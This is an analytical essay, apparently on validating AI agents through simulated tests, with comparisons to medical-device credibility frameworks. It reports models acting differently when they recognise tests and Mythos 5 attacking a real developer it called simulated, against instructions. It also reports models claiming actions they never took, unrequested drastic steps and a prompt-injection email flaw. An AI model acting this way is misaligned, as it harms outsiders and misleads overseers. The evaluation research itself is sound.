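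The method covers only one reply at a time, so it can miss problems that develop over a long conversation, although early experiments with longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. It also depends on old conversations, which won't include requests for things only the new model can do, such as controlling a user's computer. And it can miss very rare failures, since a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

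Finally, OpenAI is assessing its own products with data that outsiders can't see. The researchers also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often; guessing would be right 50% of the time. Forecasts this weak can't justify approving a model, but an outside auditor could use them to question a company's claims.

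### Smart homes and the meaning of "success"

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measures false clearances by repeating simulated tasks on real devices. The study used lights and door sensors in a home, with a camera to check what really happened. It reports false clearances as a share of simulated passes. In the invented table of insulin algorithms, that share would be 2.3% (20 of 875).

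The result depended heavily on what counted as success. In the simulator, commands to switch a light on or off succeeded in all 240 trials, but the same trials gave four different results in the real home.

| What had to be true | Failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The new state was in place when the command reported that it was complete | 240 |
| The home's software showed the right state when the agent checked | 20 |
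| The camera showed the right state when the agent checked | 42 |
| The light reached the right state in the end | 0 |

The failures the camera recorded lasted less than a second, which would matter little for a lamp but more for a heater if an agent switched it off, checked too early and acted on the wrong answer. The results also support the FDA's preference for narrow questions, because "Did the agent turn off the light?" has four answers here, with failure rates from 0% to 100%.

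Most of these trials followed fixed instructions. In 32 further trials, a live language-model agent chose the actions. The camera recorded 12 failures in those trials, and the light again always ended in the right state.

The researchers then tried to predict false clearances. They grouped earlier trials by features such as the kind of success, whether the light was going on or off, and the route the command took. For a group with *n* simulated passes and *k* real failures, the predicted risk is

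(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

If none of 30 passes had failed, this would give 1.6% rather than zero, which is sensible because 30 trials can't rule out a rare failure.

The researchers fixed these predictions before testing them on a new route, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. The passes on this route came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from the original simulator, so the test covers a smaller gap between simulation and reality. Over 132 trials in 11 sessions, the predictions were more accurate every time than a simpler method that ignored the kind of success. But in seven of the last eight sessions, a table of each device's usual delays was more accurate still. The table worked best when the researchers used curtains to keep the lighting steady, and they suggest that their own method may cope better when conditions change.

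SimVerity ends with one of three decisions. It *clears* a simulated pass if the physical evidence supports it, *escalates* if passes have failed in reality, and *abstains* if the evidence isn't good enough. For example, it abstains when the room is so bright that the camera can't detect whether the lamp is on. The abstain rule is useful because without it a company could leave out the trials it couldn't check and report near-perfect agreement on the rest.

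Adding a second simulator did not help. The two never disagreed on a case that both could evaluate, and both missed the same real failures. Requiring both to pass lowered the measured risk slightly, but only because the second simulator couldn't handle the shortest delays, so those cases were left out. As with several versions of one world model, the simulators may agree only because they share a mistake.

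The rates don't apply to other buildings. In an office and a second home, the researchers found no false clearances on the measures they could check, because the devices there reported a change only after confirming it. The cameras at both sites were too slow to check delays under a second. The method may be reusable, but each home would need its own measurements. The prediction test covers only one home and one new route.

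### A certificate based on simulated tests

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes certificates for agents that work in fields such as banking and healthcare. Each certificate states what the agent may do, which rules it must follow and how independently it may act. This is similar to a context of use or an operational design domain. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations, and a language model judges the agent's responses.

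| Share of scenarios passed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least 95% | Approved |
| 80% to under 95% | Conditional: a person must review the agent before use |
| Under 80% | Rejected |

Usefully, the certificate applies to only one version of the agent. It becomes invalid if the code, the underlying model or the description of the industry changes.

But no evidence links the 95% threshold to what happens in use. Tuan and Sanyal call both thresholds illustrative and say they haven't calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot study reached 95%. An agent could also reach 95% despite a serious fault. If 4% of the scenarios tested whether a bank's agent catches customers on a sanctions list, an agent that failed all of those scenarios could still be approved.

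The pilot mainly tested the quality of the scenarios, not the safety of certified agents. The researchers generated 1,800 scenarios by four methods and checked them against 125 legal requirements. Their own method covered 48.3% of the requirements, though the certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage. Scenarios based on different types of customer covered 33.1%. The researchers' method also did better than the other two, one of which gave a language model only the agent's role and industry, but those differences could have been due to chance.

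They also planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the scenarios would expose them. Their method exposed 40% of the faults in the main experiment, the lowest share of the four methods, although the differences were not statistically significant. When two other language models wrote the scenarios, the method exposed 51% and 56%. These figures are more informative about false clearances than the pass mark is, because they suggest that an agent with a serious fault would often get through the tests without showing it.

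The judge was also a language model, and in the main experiment the same model wrote the scenarios. The paper discloses that Tuan also founded the company that develops the certification platform. The company expects the platform to help customers comply with Vietnam's new AI law, which treats AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and gives firms until September 2027 to meet its requirements. A bank could be using such certificates before anyone knows how often approved agents fail.

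The paper's most direct link to real outcomes is a single case at a Vietnamese bank. An agent that screened new customers ran in shadow mode, processing real cases without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulated tests then identified the setting. Shadow mode could supply the missing comparator if the company ran many agents this way, including ones that had passed the simulated tests, and recorded how often each verdict turned out to be wrong.

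## What if the AI system notices that the test is simulated?

A simulated artery responds to a stent the same way whether or not anyone is assessing it, and an insulin-dosing algorithm would treat a virtual patient differently from a real one only if someone had programmed it to. The credibility rules for medical simulations therefore check whether the simulator is accurate, not whether the product can detect the simulation. A capable language model, however, may notice an odd file name or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave, conclude that it is being tested, and act differently. The test result can then be wrong even if the simulator correctly predicts the consequences of every action.

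*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test and not in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) distinguishes between a system's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to consider the question and act on the answer. A test result is biased in this way only if the system both recognizes the test and acts on that recognition.

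### The size of the bias

Suppose a system recognises a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *r* in those and at rate *p* in the rest. The test then measures

(1 − *a*)*p* + *ar*

If the system recognises half of the tests and never misbehaves in them (*a* = 0.5, *r* = 0), the measured rate is half of *p*. For example, if *p* were 2%, the measured rate would be 1%. More runs would not correct this. After 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the system would wrongly pass a limit of 1.5%.

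The bias can also go the other way. A system that concludes that its surroundings are fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid, because nobody can get hurt. In that case *r* is higher than *p*, and the test produces false alarms.

Systems sometimes suspect a test in real use too. If this happens in a share *b* of real cases, the real rate of misbehaviour is (1 − *b*)*p* + *br*, and the test is wrong by

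(*a* − *b*)(*r* − *p*)

The error is zero if the system behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test (*r* = *p*), or if it suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use (*a* = *b*). Developers can therefore reduce the error by making the system's behaviour more consistent or the test more realistic.

The formula assumes that the recognised tests are otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful. Tests that offer a blatant temptation may be both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to provoke misbehaviour.

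### Measuring recognition

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, sort the existing measures into three groups.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The model sees a conversation and says whether it was a test | The question itself raises the idea |
| Reading the reasoning | Another model searches the written reasoning for mentions of a test | It misses recognition that the model doesn't write down |
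| Reading the internals | A detector looks for signs of recognition in the numbers the model computes | No detector is reliable yet |

Li and colleagues used the first method on 12 models and 746 records of tests and real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

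These scores depend partly on the method, since choosing the questions separately for each model raised some of them by up to 0.08. The AI model that had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations. Every model that judged the conversations rated those with Claude models as more like real use.

A model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test, and can suggest the wrong trend. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When AISI asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that recognition was becoming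 less common.

If the newer model never misbehaved in tests it recognised, an evaluator could correct for the bias by dividing the measured rate by 1 − *a*. This would raise the estimate by about 2% using the 2.3% figure for *a*, but by 83% using the 45.5% figure.

Reading the model's internals could avoid both problems, but the results so far are discouraging. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple detector could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with scores above 0.7. Yet its readings correlated only weakly with what the models wrote about being tested, below 0.19 in every case. Either the models recognised many tests without mentioning it, or the detector was picking up something else, such as the style of exam questions.

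To find out whether such detectors work, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from the model's internals before it appeared. Their best detector had a typical score of 0.72 across four sets of prompts and was close to guessing on one of them. This should have been an easy case, because the model reacted mainly to conspicuous cues such as multiple-choice questions.

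### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems behave differently when they notice a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%. The gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it seems to be under observation and how often it complies when it doesn't. The paper also cites a finding that stated awareness of being tested has little effect on behaviour.

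On the other side, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal computations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios staged to tempt it. This is fairly direct evidence that *r* was lower than *p* for that model in those scenarios.

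Both sets of results can be correct, since the effect may differ between models and between kinds of test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A developer who has measured *a* therefore knows little about *r*, and has to measure both again for each new model. One way to do this, based on Anthropic's experiment, is to run the same scenarios with the model's awareness turned up and down. But this requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and the adjustment may change other things about the model.

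### More realistic tests

Many safety tests of language models are *automated audits*. One AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the software tools, while the model under test responds. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes an attempt to make these audits harder to recognise. At each step, the auditor drafts four moves. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

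To measure realism, the researchers showed one audit and one real conversation to a copy of the tested model and asked it which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would choose the audit about half the time.

| Model under test | Audit chosen, before | Audit chosen, after | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
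| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Despite the improvement, all four models could still usually recognize the audits. Running the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, also helped in coding scenarios. Combining the two methods worked best in those scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still preferred the audit only 9% of the time.

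The last column shows that three models misbehaved more in the realistic audits. The researchers' analysis suggests that this may not be only because the models stopped noticing the test, since the realistic audits also contained different situations. In the original audits, the harm was usually stated openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along, sometimes after flagging the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed, partly because the realistic audits included longer tasks with more opportunities to do so.

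GPT-5.5 scored badly in the original audits mainly because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no one else to contact. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions, so the behaviour disappeared from the results. Greater realism therefore changed *p* as well as *a* in the formula.

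Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. A developer therefore can't assume they know whether an unrealistic test overstates or understates misbehavior.

Making tests more realistic also has drawbacks. The more the auditor refined its moves, the further it strayed from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Using a similar amount of computing for longer audits found more misbehaviour but produced less realistic conversations. The model under test also helps to write its own test, which would be a serious weakness if a model used that role to protect itself, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

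An AI system can recognize a test from the task even when the simulation is realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish this from recognition caused by an unrealistic environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake output. They re-created ordinary programming tasks from AISI's own work in a simulated setting. When models were asked to pick the simulated session from a pair, the most accurate model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. When the same simulated setting offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model rated the sessions as more test-like than real ones.

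This is a problem of applicability, because the researchers had validated the setting for ordinary tasks but needed it for dangerous ones. Many dangerous situations are rare or don't yet occur in real use, so their appearance is good evidence of a test, no matter how accurate the simulation is.

### Treating reality as a test

In July 2026, AISI found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

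The institute's investigators re-created the situation in a simulation with no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 facts indicating that the developer was real and not part of the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking, even with all 16 facts. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

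The investigators call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 invalid arguments that models made about the developer, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The longer an attack went on, the more often the model said that its target was simulated, even though most of what it observed suggested that the target was real. The false belief seems to have been partly a justification for finishing the task, so a clearer "this is real" label may not be enough to prevent such attacks.

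The investigators then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In more than half of their runs, most models raised the possibility that internet services were simulated. Seven of the eight stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also stated in 89% of runs that the results of its own tools were fabricated.

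| Company | Model | Runs in which it attempted to attack an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Two opposite biases affect these figures. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack more readily, which would overstate the danger, but it may also hold back if it suspects a test of its alignment, and the figures would then be too low. GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because 89% of its runs include a statement that the tools were fake. The other 11% could have any rate and still be consistent with the overall rate of 32%. The test therefore provides very little evidence about what the model would do if it believed its surroundings were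 real.

Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. If it had recognised 45% of the tests and behaved well in all of them, it could have attacked in at most 55% of runs. It attacked in more than that, so either it recognised fewer tests than its later answers suggest, or it attacked in some of the tests it had recognised.

Later Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the decline in attacks reflects better behaviour and how much reflects better recognition of the test. A company comparing two versions of its product on the same test would normally count such a decline as progress.

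The incident and the biased test results come from different mistakes:

| | The system believes it is in a test | The system believes the situation is real |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a test** | The result may be misleading | The result is informative |
| **It is real use** | The system may do harm that it considers harmless | Normal use |

Evaluators mostly worry about the upper left cell, where the model correctly believes that it is in a simulation, which spoils the measurement. In the July incident, the model held this belief wrongly, and the possible victims were real. More realistic tests do nothing to prevent this mistake and might encourage it, because a model that has encountered many convincing simulations has more reason to doubt that a real situation is real.

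The second mistake also occurs outside cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. They therefore recommend that evaluators take misbehaviour seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation. The formula for real use supports this recommendation, because *r* contributes to real harm whenever *b* is above zero. A developer who dismisses an attack because "the model knew it was a simulation" is assuming that the model will never mistake real work for a simulation.

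### Matching awareness to real use

If awareness can be measured, developers can try to make it as common in tests as in real use, so that *a* equals *b*. Souly and colleagues argue that a test with the same mix of tasks as deployment should produce task-driven awareness at the same rate. OpenAI's replayed ChatGPT conversations came fairly close, with awareness within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

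*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) extends the idea to coding agents without needing a company's private data. An auditor continues a real programming session, taken from a public collection, after its first part and steers it toward a temptation. In one scenario, the agent's password fails while a colleague's working password is in a nearby file.

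A judge compared the continued sessions with other real ones and found them more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits the auditor invented from scratch. The models said they suspected a test in 5 of 900 audits and 1 of 100 untouched sessions. This is encouraging, although one case in 100 is compatible with a real rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The comparison also includes only stated suspicions, and the temptations were mild and could plausibly come up in an ordinary working day.

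Awareness could be added to the credibility factors that companies already rate under V&V 40. A gradation might look like this:

| Rigor | What the developer shows |
|---|---|
| Low | The system rarely mentions being tested |
| Medium | Awareness is about as common in the tests as in real use, both in written reasoning and when evaluators ask |
| High | The same is true for each type of dangerous task, and changing the system's belief about being tested does not change its behaviour |

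The low level is nearly worthless on its own, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. Developers can probably reach the medium level for everyday conversations and programming. They cannot reach the high level for most dangerous tasks, because there is little or no real use to compare the test with and no reliable way to detect when a system notices a test without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues likewise describe measuring evaluation awareness as an unsolved problem.

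The factor would therefore be more useful for rejecting evidence than for accepting it. A large difference in awareness between tests and real use is a good reason to discount a pass, while a small one only removes one objection to accepting it. Evaluators have already started to use it this way. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one advanced model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main re-creation of the July incident for a similar reason. A regulator that adopted this practice would have to treat "no verdict" as a missing test and ask for other evidence, such as closely supervised real use, because otherwise the systems best at spotting tests would face the fewest tests.

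## What if the uses and behaviours cannot be listed in advance?

Even if an AI system never notices that it is being tested, testers see its behaviour only in the situations someone built. Engineers face the same problem when they load a hip implant on a bench under a few conditions and rely on a computer model for thousands of others. They need a reason to believe that the model's error in an untested case will resemble its errors in the tested ones.

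### Why a few tests can support a wider claim

Viceconti, Juarez and Curreli (2020), in *Credibility of in silico trial technologies*, set out when such a belief is justified. They divide the gap between a measurement, *O*, and the model's prediction, *Ô*, into three errors:

*O* − *Ô* = α + ε + ν

Here α is the error from imprecise inputs (such as a bone stiffness known only within a range), ε is the error from simplifications in the theory, and ν is the software's numerical error. If α averages to zero and ν is negligible, the average gap over many experiments is roughly ε.

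This average still describes only the tested conditions. To go beyond them, the paper assumes that similar inputs produce similar errors and that the model becomes less credible the further a case lies from the tested ones.

Suppose a model of a metal implant is wrong by 3% at a load of 1,000 newtons and by 4% at 2,000. An error of 3% to 4% is then a reasonable guess for 1,500. But at 5,000 newtons the metal may bend permanently. If the model's equations describe only metal that springs back, engineers can't use the earlier tests to estimate its error at that load. They can measure the load at which permanent bending starts, so they know where to stop relying on the tests.

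Real cases usually differ from the tests in several ways at once. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) breaks the question of whether test evidence applies to a real case into smaller questions that engineers can answer separately. For example, engineers can measure how much an implant heats up in an MRI scanner when it is in a container of salt water, but the decision concerns an implant in a person.

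Engineers list how the two real settings differ (salt water or a body, one wire path or many) and how the model differs between them. For each part of the model that stays the same, they ask whether it still suits the new setting. The equations of electromagnetism apply in a body as well as in salt water, but the heat calculation needs more justification because flowing blood carries heat away. The engineers then have to explain why each changed part of the model can be trusted.

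They also need to check that the tests measured what the decision depends on. Viceconti and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the quantity of interest may be too deep in the body to measure. The final judgment is still subjective, but a reviewer can see which difference it is based on.

### Models learned from data

A later paper, *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues, 2025), argues that a model built on known causes has an advantage over a learned model because established science identifies the inputs that are necessary and sufficient to predict the result. Engineers who repeat a validation experiment in another hospital with similar inputs should therefore get similar results.

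A learned model has no such guarantee. Its developers chose inputs that worked on their data, and a factor they left out may matter elsewhere. The paper calls this an "unknown bias" and concludes that a learned model is credible only for the conditions in which someone has tested it.

The researchers concede that the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Many models of the body leave out large parts of physiology on the assumption that those parts don't matter. The 2008 diabetes simulator's error on low blood sugar came from such an omission.

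Viceconti and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a program trained to imitate a physics-based model of the hip. It predicts how much the bone deforms in a fall, in microstrains (parts per million). Its typical error was 194 microstrains and its largest was 1,282, just under the limit of 1,300, so it passed. But the largest error in a sample tends to grow with sample size, so a bigger test could easily have found a case over the limit.

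They also recommend changing each input by 1% and checking that the prediction doesn't jump. Testers could similarly reword a request to an AI agent or change a customer's name. A jump in the agent's behaviour would be useful evidence against it, but without one, testers would learn only that its behaviour is stable near the cases they tried.

### Which assumptions hold for a general-purpose AI system?

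The 2025 argument covers models that predict a single number from measured inputs. A general-purpose agent is much further than these models from meeting the theory's conditions.

| Assumption | Stress model of an implant | Simulated test of a general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs include everything that matters | Mechanics supplies most of the list | Nobody has a complete list |
| Similar cases give similar results | Usually true up to a measurable limit | Sometimes false, with no known limit |
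| Engineers can measure how far a new case is from the tested ones | They can compare loads and sizes | No agreed distance exists between two requests |
| The product stays the same | The design is fixed | Its model, tools and instructions change |

In an AI test, smoothness must hold for both the simulator's error and the agent's behaviour, so that each carries over from validated situations to new ones. At the Vietnamese bank described earlier, a setting that removed accents from names made an agent miss two matches with a sanctions list, even though a person would regard the names with and without accents as nearly identical.

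There are too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the sensible ones either.

Some results do carry over. OpenAI's replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, and the best world models rank robot policies well. These results mostly concern averages, where errors in individual cases can cancel out. A safety claim often concerns the worst cases, and accuracy on average gives little information about them.

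### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of cases and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After a thousand trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, and after 30,000 it is about 1 in 10,000. An agent that failed at the latter rate would still fail about 100 times a day if it handled a million cases daily.

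The trials also have to be independent. If a developer makes 30,000 scenarios by varying the names and dates in 100 templates, and the result depends only on the template, the test contains just 100 independent trials, so the limit is 3%.

More runs help only with situations that the simulator represents. If a share *u* of real use lies outside them and the agent fails there at rate *q*, its overall failure rate is

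(1 − *u*)*p* + *uq*

With *u* and *q* both at 1%, the second term is 1 in 10,000, and no number of simulated passes can reduce it.

| Simulated runs without a failure | Highest likely failure rate inside the simulator's range | Highest likely overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 326 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 9,700 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 10,000 |

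Increasing the number of runs from one million to 100 million barely changes the last column. The table is also optimistic because it assumes that *q* is known. Without evidence from outside the simulator's range, *q* could be as high as 100%, and the developer could claim only that the overall failure rate is below about 1%.

A developer can estimate *u* by taking a random sample of real cases and checking whether the simulator represents each one. If it represents all 300 cases in a sample, *u* is probably below 1%. Showing that *u* is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 real cases, as many as testing the agent directly without a simulator would. Checking cases may still be cheaper and safer than direct testing, since they can come from records of human staff doing the same job. But customers may treat an agent differently, and the staff records won't show those differences.

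### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Even when no test fails, the results can show how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this by estimating how often a given request would produce the unwanted behaviour if someone sent it many times. A request that the model refused in testing might still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer.

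They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same fraction, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

| Number of requests | Highest probability, as a power of ten | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
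| 10,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−2.67</sup> | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−1.78</sup> | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw nothing wrong could learn that trouble was likely at 100,000 requests. The method fits a trend to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers tested this on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some were much further off. In a safety test, it is better to forecast too high than too low. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

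However, the larger set of requests came from the same source as the smaller one, a language model following a fixed prompt for each substance. Jones and colleagues state that their method assumes test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. It therefore helps with *p*, the failure rate within the range of the test, but not with *u*. They suggest that data from a trial release could narrow the difference between test and real requests, but note that such data can't show how use will change later.

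### A product that keeps changing

All of this evidence describes one version of the agent, and the next version may behave very differently, as OpenAI's replay study found. Companies can also change an agent's instructions or tools without changing the model. If revalidation takes eight weeks and a company edits the instructions every two weeks, the evidence will be four edits out of date when it is ready.

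An agent can change without a new release. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which an agent perceives, plans, acts, reflects and learns. In the learning stage, it may update its memory, search index or policy. They call their survey of risks illustrative because new designs and tools are likely to bring new risks.

Rerunning the simulated test after an agent changes may take only hours, but it takes longer to establish that the simulator is still accurate in the situations the changed agent creates. If the agent is given a new tool, developers must also add that tool to the simulator.

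The FDA has a procedure for medical devices that contain AI and that a manufacturer intends to modify over time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can submit future changes for review along with the device itself. The plan is optional and has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** what the company intends to change.
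- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and introduce each change, and the performance the changed device must reach.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device meets the preset criteria. According to an FDA webinar of January 2025, if a change isn't on the list or the changed device misses a criterion, the company has to decide under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new application. The plan applies to only one version of the device, so if the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again for the new version.

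One rule guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. Without this fixed reference point, ten updates could each lower performance by one point and together lower it by ten, even though each step looked acceptable.

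AI developers could copy much of this. A company could write a plan to replace the language model behind its refund agent with the supplier's next version. It would commit in advance to rerunning the simulated tests, repeating a set of real cases under supervision, and going back to the old version if refund errors exceed a limit. Giving the agent access to customers' bank accounts would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

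The weakness of the FDA's procedure is that the company has to know in advance what to measure. It can easily write "install the next model" in a plan, but it can't easily list the effects. A plan written before calculator hacking first appeared, in GPT-5.1, would probably have had no criterion for it. The procedure works best for changes whose effects are narrow and predictable, such as retraining an image classifier to work with another scanner.

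A change plan also covers only the manufacturer's changes, but users and attackers change too. Viceconti and colleagues therefore want regulators to make the approval of learned models conditional on periodic retesting with new data from widely different settings. For an agent, this would mean checking recent real cases even when the software has not changed.

### Certifying a narrow use

One answer to the coverage problem is to certify a single use and leave the general system uncertified. Viceconti and colleagues recommend this for learned medical models. A developer starts with a narrow context of use and a modest amount of test data, then collects more data after approval and applies to widen the approved use.

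This works if something enforces the limits. A refund agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 cannot transfer money abroad, even if a customer persuades it to try. The developer can check these permissions in ordinary code, much as a shuttle bus can stop when it leaves its operational design domain. A written instruction to discuss only refunds is much weaker, because the agent has to interpret it.

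Even when an AI system has narrow permissions, customers and attackers can still type anything into it. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A list of an office assistant's uses might include reading emails and searching company files, and each could look safe when tested alone, but the danger came from an agent that could do both.

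Certifying each use separately therefore doesn't certify the whole agent. Ten certified uses can be combined in 1,013 ways, including 45 pairs. A developer can keep the uses apart, with separate permissions and no shared memory, but that removes much of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive. Narrow certification is a good option for a bank that wants a refund agent, but it offers little to a company releasing a general assistant to the public.

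### Refusing to judge outside tested conditions

Another answer is to give no verdict where there is no evidence, as the smart-home study did and as the proposed levels for world models require. Viceconti and colleagues similarly recommended in 2020 that developers use data-driven models only within the range of inputs they have validated.

An evaluator can refuse simply and honestly, although this leaves the regulator with a gap. An agent in use needs a way to detect unfamiliar cases and hand them to a person. Suppose it handles a million cases, of which 1% are outside the tested range, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary cases.

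| | Outside the tested range | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to a person | 9,000 | 19,800 |
| Left to the agent | 1,000 | 970,200 |

Staff have to deal with 28,800 cases, fewer than a third of which are actually unfamiliar. In return, if the agent fails in 1% of the unfamiliar cases it handles itself, its failures in such cases fall from 100 to 10.

That calculation assumes that the missed cases are no harder than the others. They may well be harder, because a case that looks ordinary but isn't can mislead both the detector and the agent. If the agent fails in 10% of the missed cases, the number of failures returns to 100, and the detector has added work for staff without reducing failures.

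The detector also needs validation, but its developers can test it only on unfamiliar cases they thought of or happened to record. Refusal therefore reduces the coverage problem without solving it. Refusal is most useful when stopping is safe and a person is available, as with a loan application that can wait until morning. An agent halfway through moving a company's files may do damage by stopping.

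### Using simulation to find failures

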